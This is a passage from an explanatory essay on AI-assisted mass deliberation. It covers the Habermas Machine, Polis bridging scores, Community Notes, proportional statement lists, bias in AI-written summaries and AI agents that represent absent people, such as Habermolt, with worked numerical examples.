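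Each room also used only one language, so participants heard only from people who spoke it. The forum showed that software can moderate hundreds of discussions in many languages, but it didn't test whether people can deliberate across languages.

Meta has held smaller forums since:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 | 6,488 |
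| October 2023 | Generative AI | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 5 | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with other companies | 2 | 503 |

In the 2023 forum, people who had never used ChatGPT began with more cautious views than those who had. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the two groups generally moved towards each other. Meta says the forum on bullying played a direct part in its decision to offer creators of virtual spaces "mute assist", a speech-detection tool.

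### The Habermas Machine

On the Stanford platform, people speak directly to one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system where participants communicate through drafts written by a machine, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

A small group receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons. One language model reads the opinions and drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the leading drafts to the group, whose members rank those drafts themselves. Members then criticize the winner in writing, and the two models use the criticisms to produce a revised set. The group ranks the revised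 drafts, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The software's vote counting helps compromises win. Suppose five households from the courtyard use the system, and it produces three drafts: all parking, all garden, or four parking spaces with a clear lane. Two households rank parking first and the garden last, two rank them the other way round, and the fifth ranks the compromise first. The compromise has only one first-choice vote, but three of the five households prefer it to parking, and three prefer it to the garden. The compromise wins because the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares drafts in pairs.

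Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested the system with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which reviews the debate about the system. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

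Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found no such effect when people only shared their opinions with one another. They repeated the study with a sample that matched the UK population, and groups again converged on some topics.

The system initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them. After participants criticised the first draft, it gave minorities more than their share, perhaps because people who disliked the draft had more to say about it. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that summaries written by other language models systematically underrepresented minority views. Organisers would need to test each system for both errors.

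In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that designers should build fairness into each part of such a system. The rule for counting votes is the easiest part to adjust. Suppose three people would score one draft 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. Adding up the scores favours the first draft, by 19 to 18, but a rule based only on the least satisfied person's score favours the second. Both rules let people gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, which is one reason to ask people to rank the drafts instead.

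Tessler and colleagues suggest that the design could in principle serve very large groups, but the experiment used small ones. For 8 billion people and 32 drafts, the reward model would have to make 256 billion predictions. That might be feasible, but the model writing the drafts would first need some way to condense 8 billion opinions.

The Habermas Machine would also be hard for outsiders to check. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that people should be able to repeat the calculation behind a democratic decision. Anyone could recount the predicted votes, but nobody could easily explain why the model predicted them. Asking a random sample of participants to rank all the drafts themselves would at least show how often the predictions were wrong.

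### Four kinds of friction

Enabling people to exchange views doesn't mean they will take in what others say. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI and deliberation, describe four kinds of "friction" that get in the way online:

- Cognitive frictions are limits and biases in how people handle information. For example, someone who hears a claim from five friends may treat it as five pieces of evidence, even if all five read the same article.
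- Social frictions include hostility between political camps and pressure to agree with one's own side. People also tend to think their opponents are more extreme than they are.
- Platform-design frictions come from features such as unlimited posting, which lets a few people dominate, and reply buttons, which make personal attacks easy.
- Market frictions arise because sites funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and divisive posts keep them there.

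These make one another worse. People with too much to read fall back on party loyalty, for instance, which makes divisive posts more effective.

All three helped develop deliberation.io, an open-source platform meant to reduce these frictions. It limits how much each person can post and has no direct replies. People verify their identity but can take part under a pseudonym. Organisers can choose which AI tools to add. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues explain that anyone can inspect and reuse the code, so a city could run its own version without advertising.

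Experiments support several tools of this kind. Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's suggestions for rewording messages improved conversations between political opponents without changing their policy views. Braley and colleagues found in 2025 that showing people the actual distribution of opinions increased agreement across parties. But Enríquez and colleagues say that such studies show only that the parts can work in carefully designed settings. It is still unclear whether they work reliably in real deployments. A good test of the whole platform would be to randomly assign residents of one town to discuss the same question on either deliberation.io or an ordinary online forum.

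Removing replies makes it harder to attack someone personally, but also to answer them. An objection may never reach the person whose argument it concerns unless the platform makes sure they see it.

### Whether a machine's draft can carry a deliberation

Enríquez and colleagues welcome tools that find agreement among statements people have written, as Polis does. They are wary of tools that write the agreement themselves, because these might replace deliberation rather than support it. People need time to understand other views and reconsider their own, and Enríquez and colleagues say this process "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. A system that settles a question in 15 minutes would seem to compress it.

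However, the Dallas weekend was not much slower. If each of the five subjects had one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, participants spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. Half of that was group discussion, so each person had about 44 seconds to speak per proposal. Participants could also think during meals and evenings, but the difference in time is too small to show that one method is deliberation and the other isn't.

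Enríquez found in 2025 that people's positions became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to explain their reasons, even though it gave them no new information and they heard from nobody else. The Habermas Machine's success in reducing division therefore doesn't show that people need to exchange views to become more moderate.

A more serious objection is to the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. A system that selects drafts for predicted approval may leave out a reason that half the group dislikes, even if those people most need to hear it.

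The Habermas Machine provides part of a deliberation, since people give reasons, read a draft written in response and criticise it. But others see a person's reason only if it appears in a draft. If the draft says "keep a clear lane", the neighbours learn what a woman on the ground floor wants, but not that she has needed an ambulance twice this year.

Designers could attach the most important reasons to each draft, in the words of the people who gave them. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested a related idea with 44 students, who tried to write policies on wages and hiring that would win broad support. Some could see only how much support a model predicted their policies would get from 90 people interviewed earlier. Others could also listen to recordings of those people explaining their views. These students reported understanding other perspectives better, and their proposals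 acknowledged more points of view. The study was small and relied partly on students' own reports, and Ravi and colleagues don't claim that using Agora is equivalent to deliberating with other people.

A larger experiment could compare the methods directly by randomly assigning people to a live discussion, an exchange of machine-written drafts, or an exchange of drafts with people's own reasons attached. Each group would have the same amount of time. Afterwards, each participant would explain the case against their own view, and people who held the opposing view would judge whether the explanation was fair. If the people who saw only drafts did as well as those who talked, it would be hard to argue that the machine had deliberated for them.

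*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even a very good mediator would be limited by human attention, because people have to read, write and come back for another round.

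## Combining millions of statements into one result

Nobody can read millions of contributions, so organisers also have to reduce them to something short. They can publish a map of which groups hold which opinions, a few statements that together cover the main views, or a single text for everyone to accept or reject.

In the courtyard example, a map would place the 24 households that want parking on one side and the 16 that want a garden on the other. It might also mark "keep a lane clear for ambulances" as a statement both sides support. A list might have three statements from the parking side and two from the garden side. A text would be a resolution such as "four spaces and a clear lane".

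| Output | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Finding where people divide and where they agree, before anyone drafts a proposal | A decision, and most of the reasons behind people's votes |
| List | Showing decision-makers the range of views and how common each one is | Views too rare to earn a place, and any choice between the rest |
| Text | Laws, treaties and other decisions that need exact wording | Disagreement, unless the text records it |

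### How Polis draws a map

Polis, the open-source tool that Taiwan used in its consultation on ride-hailing, is the best-known way to make such a map. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 271 Polis conversations and studied 119 of them closely. The largest had more than 33,000 participants, supporters of a left-wing German movement called Aufstehen, but the median had only 332. A conversation works like this:

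1. The organisers write some opening statements, usually about two dozen. Participants can add their own, of up to 140 characters.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Nobody can reply to a statement.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
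4. It reduces the table to two dimensions by finding the two directions in which people's votes differ most (principal component analysis). Each person becomes a point on a flat map, close to others who voted the same way.
5. It sorts the points into between two and five groups. To do this, it picks a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats (k-means clustering).
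6. It ranks the statements by how much agreement they have in every group.

For the ranking, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares together:

score = (1 + agree₁)/(2 + votes₁) × (1 + agree₂)/(2 + votes₂) × …

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so a statement with no votes starts at 50 per cent and a single early vote can't push it to 0 or 100 per cent.

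Suppose the map has one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everyone has voted on two statements:

| Statement | Agree, of 100 | Agree, of 50 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 20 | 110 | 91/102 × 21/52 = 0.36 |
| Second | 70 | 35 | 105 | 71/102 × 36/52 = 0.48 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second ranks higher because most people in both groups agree with it. Ranking statements by whether groups that usually disagree both support them is called bridging.

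The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, describes the formula in *Group Informed Consensus* as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. Even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. If only five of the 50 agreed, the second factor would be 6/52, and the score couldn't rise above 0.12 however popular the statement was with the other group.

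Remesh, the software behind the Global Dialogues surveys, uses a simpler rule. Organisers usually define the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and a statement's score is its level of agreement in the group that agrees with it least. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule and Polis's can rank statements differently. For example, two statements might each have 60 supporters across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The first has 42 supporters in the large group and 18 in the small one, or 60 per cent of each. The second has 30 in each, or 43 per cent of the large group and all of the small one. Remesh's rule scores the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43. Without smoothing, Polis's rule scores the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, even though most of the large group doesn't support it.

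*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the minimum rule but acknowledges that the rule captures only a narrow idea of consensus. It proposes a formula with two settings. One sets where the score falls between overall agreement and the minimum, and the other sets how much a group's size matters. If countries were weighted by the square root of their population, for instance, India would have about 11 times as much weight as Haiti, instead of about 120 times. Organisers of a worldwide deliberation would have to choose such settings before seeing the votes, because afterwards everyone would know which choice favoured them.

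### How far to trust the map

Some of what a map shows comes from the software. Polis always sorts participants into at least two groups, so a population with no real divide would still appear divided. It reported exactly two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. Whenever new votes arrive, Polis adjusts the previous grouping instead of starting again, so the final map depends partly on earlier groupings. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily better, but press reports and research papers often present the number of groups as a fact about the public.

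Relying on one grouping can also distort the ranking. Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to data in which French voters had marked every candidate they approved of in the 2007 presidential election. Forty-seven per cent of voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but the method ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where the software had drawn the line between groups.

Blair and colleagues propose dividing people by their votes on each statement in turn. In the courtyard, they would check whether "keep a clear lane" has support among both those who agree and those who disagree with "we need more parking", then do the same for "children need somewhere to play" and every other statement, and average the results. Bayrou came first by this method. The ranking also held up when they hid most of the votes, while Polis's ranking did not. When very few votes remained, Polis's ranking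 was negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data. In the median real Polis dataset they looked at, about 85 per cent of the possible votes were missing.

Polis is also designed to show participants more of the statements that people have already agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to come up next as an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected. A bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Organisers also rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted, and Polis doesn't tell people when their statements are rejected. Favouring popular statements would be a poor choice for the long reflection, because the most valuable statement may be one that most people dislike at first.

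It would also be hard to map who agrees with whom worldwide. About one in six participants in Gelauff's conversations submitted a statement. At that rate, 8 billion people would submit at least 1.3 billion. If each person cast 30 votes, about the median, each statement would get around 190, enough to estimate its overall support to within seven points. But fewer than one in a million pairs of people would have voted on the same statement. Organisers could solve this by showing everyone the same ten statements first, using those votes to place people on the map, and spreading each person's other 20 votes over new statements.

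Many of the 1.3 billion statements would be near-copies. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who face too many posts tend to add their own ideas without noticing anyone else's. A language model could merge the copies, but it would have to keep statements with different meanings separate, such as "parking" and "parking, but only if an ambulance can still get in".

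Maps are most useful early on, as material for people who will deliberate. In 2022, five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants fed into Austria's national climate assembly. The software is cheap, but a thorough analysis of one such conversation typically takes dozens of hours of skilled work, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024). Language models should reduce the hours needed.

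Like a survey, bridging can't reveal an error that every group shares. In ancient Athens, a defence of slavery would probably have ranked near the top.

### Community Notes

X's Community Notes continually uses bridging to choose which users' corrections, or notes, to publish. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings of these notes by about a million people.

Nobody tells the system which camp a person belongs to. It works this out with a statistical model that predicts each rating on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

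predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general baseline, iᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and iₙ measures how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint. The positions of the rater and the note on a line that mostly matches the political left and right are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. To be published, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and must pass several other checks.

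Suppose a typical rating is 0.4, and half the raters are at +1 on the line and half at −1. If everyone on one side rates a note 1 and everyone on the other rates it 0, the model fits this exactly with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.1, so the note falls below the threshold. If 90 per cent of the raters on each side rate it 1 and the rest rate it 0, iₙ is 0.5 and the note is above the threshold.

But the note clears the threshold only after enough people have rated it. The model treats each note as if it began with about nine average ratings, so the first few real ratings have a limited effect on its score. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. After k ratings, the successful note in this example would score about 0.5 × k/(k + 9), which reaches 0.40 at 36 ratings.

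This makes it harder for a few allies to get a note published, but it also means X publishes only about one note in ten, on average 26 hours after the post. By then most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm, publishes 6 per cent of proposed notes. A deliberation that lasted for years could wait for more ratings.

The single line is a bigger concern. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 72 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement along the second divide, but only 12 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. But if a note persuades people with the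 same politics, some of whom trust institutions and some of whom don't, the system doesn't count this as agreement across a divide. The world's disagreements about religion, wealth and the treatment of animals are even less likely to fit on one line.

Small languages are also at a disadvantage. X publishes 7.8 per cent of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that the figure for Greek would be 11.7 per cent if those notes received as many ratings as others, so the main problem is a shortage of raters. A worldwide system would have to recruit people to rate statements in small languages, or translate the statements for others to rate.

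### A list that gives each view its share

Bridging tends to reward statements that nobody minds, which can be bland. A list can instead include statements that different people strongly agree with. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to write such a list by combining a language model with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The model writes the statements and predicts how well each would represent each person.

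The method aims for proportional representation. If a list has k statements for n people, the software assigns n/k people to each statement, and any n/k people who think alike should be represented. More exactly, the list fails if everyone in a group of at least that size rates their assigned statement below some level, and there is another statement that all of them would rate at or above that level.

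With 40 households and five statements, each statement represents eight households. Suppose 24 households want parking: eight want as many spaces as possible, eight want spaces for visitors and eight want parking with a clear lane. Another eight want a vegetable garden, and the last eight want a playground. If the manager chose the five statements with the most support, all five could be versions of "we need parking", because 24 households would agree with each. That list would fail the test, because the eight households that want a vegetable garden could all name a statement that represents them better.

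To build a better list, the software scores a statement by taking the eight households that rate it highest and using the lowest of their ratings. It looks for the statement with the highest score, assigns those eight households to it, and repeats the process with the remaining 32. Fish and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind always passes the test if the model's drafts and predictions are perfect.

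Because real models are imperfect, the researchers also tested the method in practice. They collected opinions about abortion policy from 100 Americans and produced five statements. They then surveyed another 100 Americans and matched each of them to one of the five. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a strong result on such a divisive subject, but it shows that people recognised their own views, not that they found the whole list fair. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice than by one from Polis.

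The follow-up paper, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), considers the length of the statements. If 90 per cent of people hold one view and 10 per cent hold the opposite, giving each view one statement of equal length would mislead readers about how common the views are. The paper's stricter rule gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

For 8 billion people, a list of five statements would guarantee a place only to groups of at least 1.6 billion. It would take 100 statements to guarantee a place to a group of 80 million, and 8,000 for a group of a million, which is more than most people would read. In the courtyard, the woman who has needed an ambulance belongs to just one of forty households, so she isn't guaranteed a statement. Proportional lists report common opinions well, but organisers would need a separate way to find important arguments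 that few people make.

### What summaries lose

A law, a treaty or a constitution needs a single text. The Habermas Machine writes one for a small group, but organisers usually have to start from a summary when thousands of people take part.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models write such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions by asking ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, each to a different group of 300 Americans. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged how well a summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. The researchers call the collection DeliberationBank.

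They used these evaluations to train a small model that predicts how people would rate a summary, then used it to compare 18 language models. All 18 represented minority views less well than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions with unusual content scored about 0.04 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by about 0.001. Opinions from people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them also scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives.

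These two minorities hardly overlapped. One participant made the rare argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but didn't think of it as a minority view. Asking people whether they feel like outsiders would therefore miss many of those whose arguments are most likely to disappear.

The gaps are small, and they come from the trained model, whose predictions matched human ratings only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect). The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the bias was consistent, and it would grow with each level of a worldwide summary. If each of five levels kept 95 per cent of the common arguments and 90 per cent of the rare ones, 77 per cent of the common arguments but only 59 per cent of the rare ones would reach the final text.

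Scores rose as the models summarised more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The paper treats this as a weakness, but it is also encouraging, because a summary of 300 people's opinions represented each person about as well as a summary of 100. If contributions were short enough to summarise in batches of 300, covering the whole world would take four levels of summaries instead of five.

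*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a way for participants to catch omissions. The software would link every clause of a draft to the contributions behind it. To check a link, it would remove the contribution and see whether the clause changed when the model rewrote it. Each participant could challenge up to three clauses per round, or five if they belonged to a poorly represented group. Every draft would also have to state a conflict of values that it leaves unresolved. The design is sensible, but so far it is only a proposal. If even one person in a hundred challenged a single clause, a worldwide process would have 80 million challenges to settle. Asking a random sample of contributors to check the draft, with extra people from small groups, would reveal most systematic errors with much less work.

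### The synod and the Great National Debate

People who write summaries also leave things out. From 2021 to 2024 the Catholic Church held a worldwide consultation, the Synod on Synodality, about how its members should make decisions together. Parishes held meetings and reported to their dioceses, the dioceses reported to national bishops' conferences, and the conferences reported to Rome. In the United States about 700,000 people took part, roughly 1 per cent of the country's Catholics. About 22,000 reports from American parishes and other groups became 290 documents, which the bishops condensed into a single national report.

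In October 2022 the Vatican turned the national reports into a working document and sent it back to the dioceses for comment. Seven continental assemblies then discussed it, and two assemblies in Rome, in October 2023 and October 2024, wrote the conclusions. Most of the voting members in Rome were bishops, but some were lay people, including women, who had never voted at a synod before.

Some of the most disputed subjects remained through several rounds of condensing but were dropped near the end. The working document for the 2023 assembly referred to LGBTQ+ people, but the assembly's report avoided the term. James Martin, a Jesuit priest and voting member, said he was disappointed but not surprised. In 2024 Pope Francis assigned separate study groups several contested questions, including whether women could become deacons. People with authority made both decisions deliberately, so a more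 accurate summary would not have prevented them.

The synod also reported disagreement well. Members in Rome voted on each paragraph of the final document, and the Vatican published the counts, so readers can see where agreement was weakest. The paragraph that left the question of women deacons open drew the most opposition, passing by 258 votes to 97.

France's Great National Debate involved a similar share of the population but had much less time. The government presented the results on 8 April 2019, about three weeks after the website stopped taking contributions. The polling company OpinionWay analysed the online answers with the help of software. A group of consultancies led by Roland Berger handled letters, reports of meetings, and the notebooks in which residents had written their grievances at some 16,000 town halls.

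Critics objected that the official questionnaire had no question about bringing back the wealth tax, one of the Yellow Vests' main demands. People could raise it in their own words, but a count of answers to the official questions would not include it. The notebooks went into archives where few people could easily read them. In March 2025 the National Assembly voted unanimously to ask the government to make them public.

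Many Catholic dioceses and national conferences published their reports, so members could compare one stage with the next. The French public could read the conclusions but for years had no easy access to the notebooks behind them. Publishing the documents from each stage, with names removed, is an easy safeguard for any large process, whether people or machines write the summaries.

Researchers could also use the synod's reports to test whether people or language models lose more when they summarize. They could have language models condense the same parish reports that bishops' staff condensed, then ask parishioners which version better reflects what they said, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

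### When majorities contradict one another

A process that left nothing out could still produce an incoherent result. Suppose three people are deciding whether humanity should start settling other stars this century. They all agree that it should do so only if settlement would be safe and later generations would approve of it.

| | Safe? | Would later generations approve? | Start settling? |
|---|---|---|---|
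| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Two of the three think settlement would be safe and two think later generations would approve, but two oppose settlement. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can accept any consistent set of individual judgements, give everyone equal influence, treat every statement in the same way and always produce a complete and consistent result.

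Polis and Remesh score each statement separately, so contradictory statements can all rank highly. A language model that combined them into one text might repeat the contradiction. It might also drop one of the three majority views and produce a text that reads well, and readers would not know that a view had been left out.

If organisers followed the votes on the reasons, humanity would start settling the stars against the wishes of most people. Humanity would not go if they followed the vote on the conclusion instead, but it would have no reason for staying that most people accept. The second option is safer for an irreversible step, because people who have waited can still change their minds.

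A high threshold for support can also prevent contradictions. If more than two thirds of people accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one. Even with no overlap, the three groups who reject a statement add up to less than the whole population, so at least one person accepts all three. If that person's views are consistent, so are the three statements.

The Global Citizens' Assembly required at least 85 per cent support for each of its 22 calls to action. For any six calls, at most 90 per cent of members (6 × 15) rejected one or more, so at least 10 per cent accepted all six. If each member voted consistently, any contradiction among the calls would therefore have to involve at least seven of them. But a high threshold excludes most questions on which people are divided.

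Another option is to have people vote on whole texts, as groups do with the Habermas Machine, so that organisers can check each draft for contradictions before the vote. Organisers can also show people the contradiction and ask them to keep talking. Ben might explain why later generations would object, and if that persuaded Ana, the majority's answers would be consistent.

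## Letting AI agents speak for people who are absent

People's time is the scarcest resource in a worldwide deliberation, and asking them to keep talking takes more of it. A small language model can read everyone's contributions for a few million dollars, but nobody can attend every discussion that affects them. Some researchers therefore want to give each person an AI representative, an agent that learns their views and takes part when they are absent, whereas an AI mediator only helps people who are present.

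### From augmented democracy to AI representatives

The physicist César Hidalgo, then at MIT, popularised the idea in a TED talk released in 2019. In one two-year session of the US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. A citizen who spent ten minutes on each would need about two hours a day for two years. Hidalgo imagined a senate of software agents, each representing one citizen. People would train their agent on data such as their reading habits, and choose a prediction algorithm from an open market. They could let it vote automatically or have it ask them before every vote.

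Hidalgo called letting AI agents speak for absent people "augmented democracy." In *Augmented Democracy*, a page of answers to questions about the talk, Hidalgo says that giving people more chances to vote doesn't solve the problem. When Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million, only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo proposed only unofficial, nonbinding trials and thought the software of the time was not good enough to represent anyone.

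Language models have made the idea practical enough to try. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes an agent for every citizen that would vote on all legislation. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a more cautious version, in which the agent would predict its owner's answer to a new question and check the prediction with them, so that both learned how often it needed to ask.

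Schneier and Sanders also suggest agents for children, animals and future generations. Future generations have more at stake in the long reflection than anyone now alive. But they can't correct an agent that misrepresents them, so it would express its designers' theory of what future people will want.

### How Habermolt works

Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues built the first public platform where agents deliberate for absent people. They named it Habermolt, and *Habermolt* describes how it works:

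1. The agent interviews its user and decides what to save in its memory, a text document that it draws on for every topic.
2. At intervals chosen by the user, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.
3. The agent writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. If it joined on its own initiative, the user may not even know about the discussion.
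4. The agent can read the other agents' opinions. If it thinks they have missed an important position, it can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
5. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method.
6. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next visit, then recalculates the winner. There are no rounds and no automatic end.
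7. Each week the platform emails the user about one thing their agent did. A language model picks the action most likely to have misrepresented them. The user can edit it, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, a statement wins if it beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose nine agents prefer parking to a garden by 7 to 2, a garden to a playground by 6 to 3, and a playground to parking by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by the winner's votes in its narrowest victory. Parking beats the playground through the garden with a strength of 6, while the playground beats parking directly with a strength of 5. Parking also has the stronger chain against the garden, with a strength of 7 against 5, so parking wins.

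By late May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations on the platform. That is about 15 opinions per agent, far more than most people would have written themselves.

### Whose opinion the agent writes

The researchers had no direct measure of these opinions' accuracy, so they checked how much the opinions in each discussion resembled one another. Software converted each opinion into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then scored each pair for similarity, with 1 for a perfect match. The mean similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

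All but one of the agents in that discussion had what the researchers counted as a substantial memory of their user, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about 35 words. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar to one another (0.747).

The comparison includes only 33 opinions written after a topic interview, and people who do an interview may have more unusual views. Even so, the most likely explanation is that agents with little information about their users fall back on the model's default opinions.

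Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this mathematically. On average, the position an agent expresses is

λ × (the person's view) + (1 − λ) × (the model's default)

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person tells the agent more. Suppose people's average view on some question is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, the model's default is 50, and people tell their agents enough for λ to reach 0.3. The agents will report an average of 56. Billions of people would appear to have taken part, but most of the result would come from the model.

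Chen and colleagues also worked out how much two people would choose to tell their agents if explaining themselves takes effort. When their views lie on opposite sides of the AI's default, each tells the agent more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. When both lie on the same side, one can save effort by relying on the other. Their analysis covers only two people, but the temptation to rely on others should be stronger in a large group. As with voters in a referendum, each person among billions would have almost no effect on the result, so someone who cared only about the result would tell their agent almost nothing.

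*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well models can predict individual choices. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and several others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better with people who had been to college than with those who had not.

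These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they never interviewed anyone, so a current agent should do better. But an agent that was right 77 per cent of the time would still vote against its owner's wishes on about 70 of 300 laws.

The direction of the agents' mistakes affects the overall result more than their number. If 60 per cent of people support a law and agents misreport 23 per cent of each side at random, they will record 55 per cent support, still a majority. Shared defaults, however, produce errors in one direction. If 45 per cent support the law and agents mistake 23 per cent of its opponents for supporters but make no errors the other way, they will record 58 per cent support for a law that most people oppose.

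An interview reduces the problem, but its questions bias the answers. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a discussion about banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban if their agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

### Corrections that users rarely make

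Habermolt relies on users to catch such errors, but few do. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing. The two found it at least as hard to get users to return as to represent them accurately.

When a user corrects the agent's memory, the change affects only future discussions. Earlier opinions with the same mistake stay as they are unless the user finds and edits each one, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. The platform also can't distinguish correcting an error from changing one's mind. That distinction is essential for a deliberation, because only a change of mind would show that someone had learned something. Separate buttons for the two would be an easy improvement.

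Agents also tend to agree on vague statements. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models to judge the results. Habermolt's own method scored highest for representing the agents' views, but only about 2 out of 5 for giving policymakers something they could act on. A single model told to be specific scored highest on the second measure, though the two judges disagreed sharply about how well it represented the agents' views.

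### Agents that argue harder

People can also gain influence by how they instruct their agents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied this at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent interviewed a simulated person and then represented them in a group discussion, while a separate model drafted the group's policy.

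At first the groups wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, but the groups agreed so easily that every discussion ended as early as it could. Ninety per cent of the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their group's policy. This is weak evidence of good representation, because 69 per cent also found it in the policy of a group where they had no agent.

The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities. They scored each result by how close it came to what a simulated person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave each priority 25, the differences add up to 40. The score is 100 minus half of that, or 80.

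In 5,947 of these discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the numbers their person wanted. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Telling agents to be more analytical made no significant difference.

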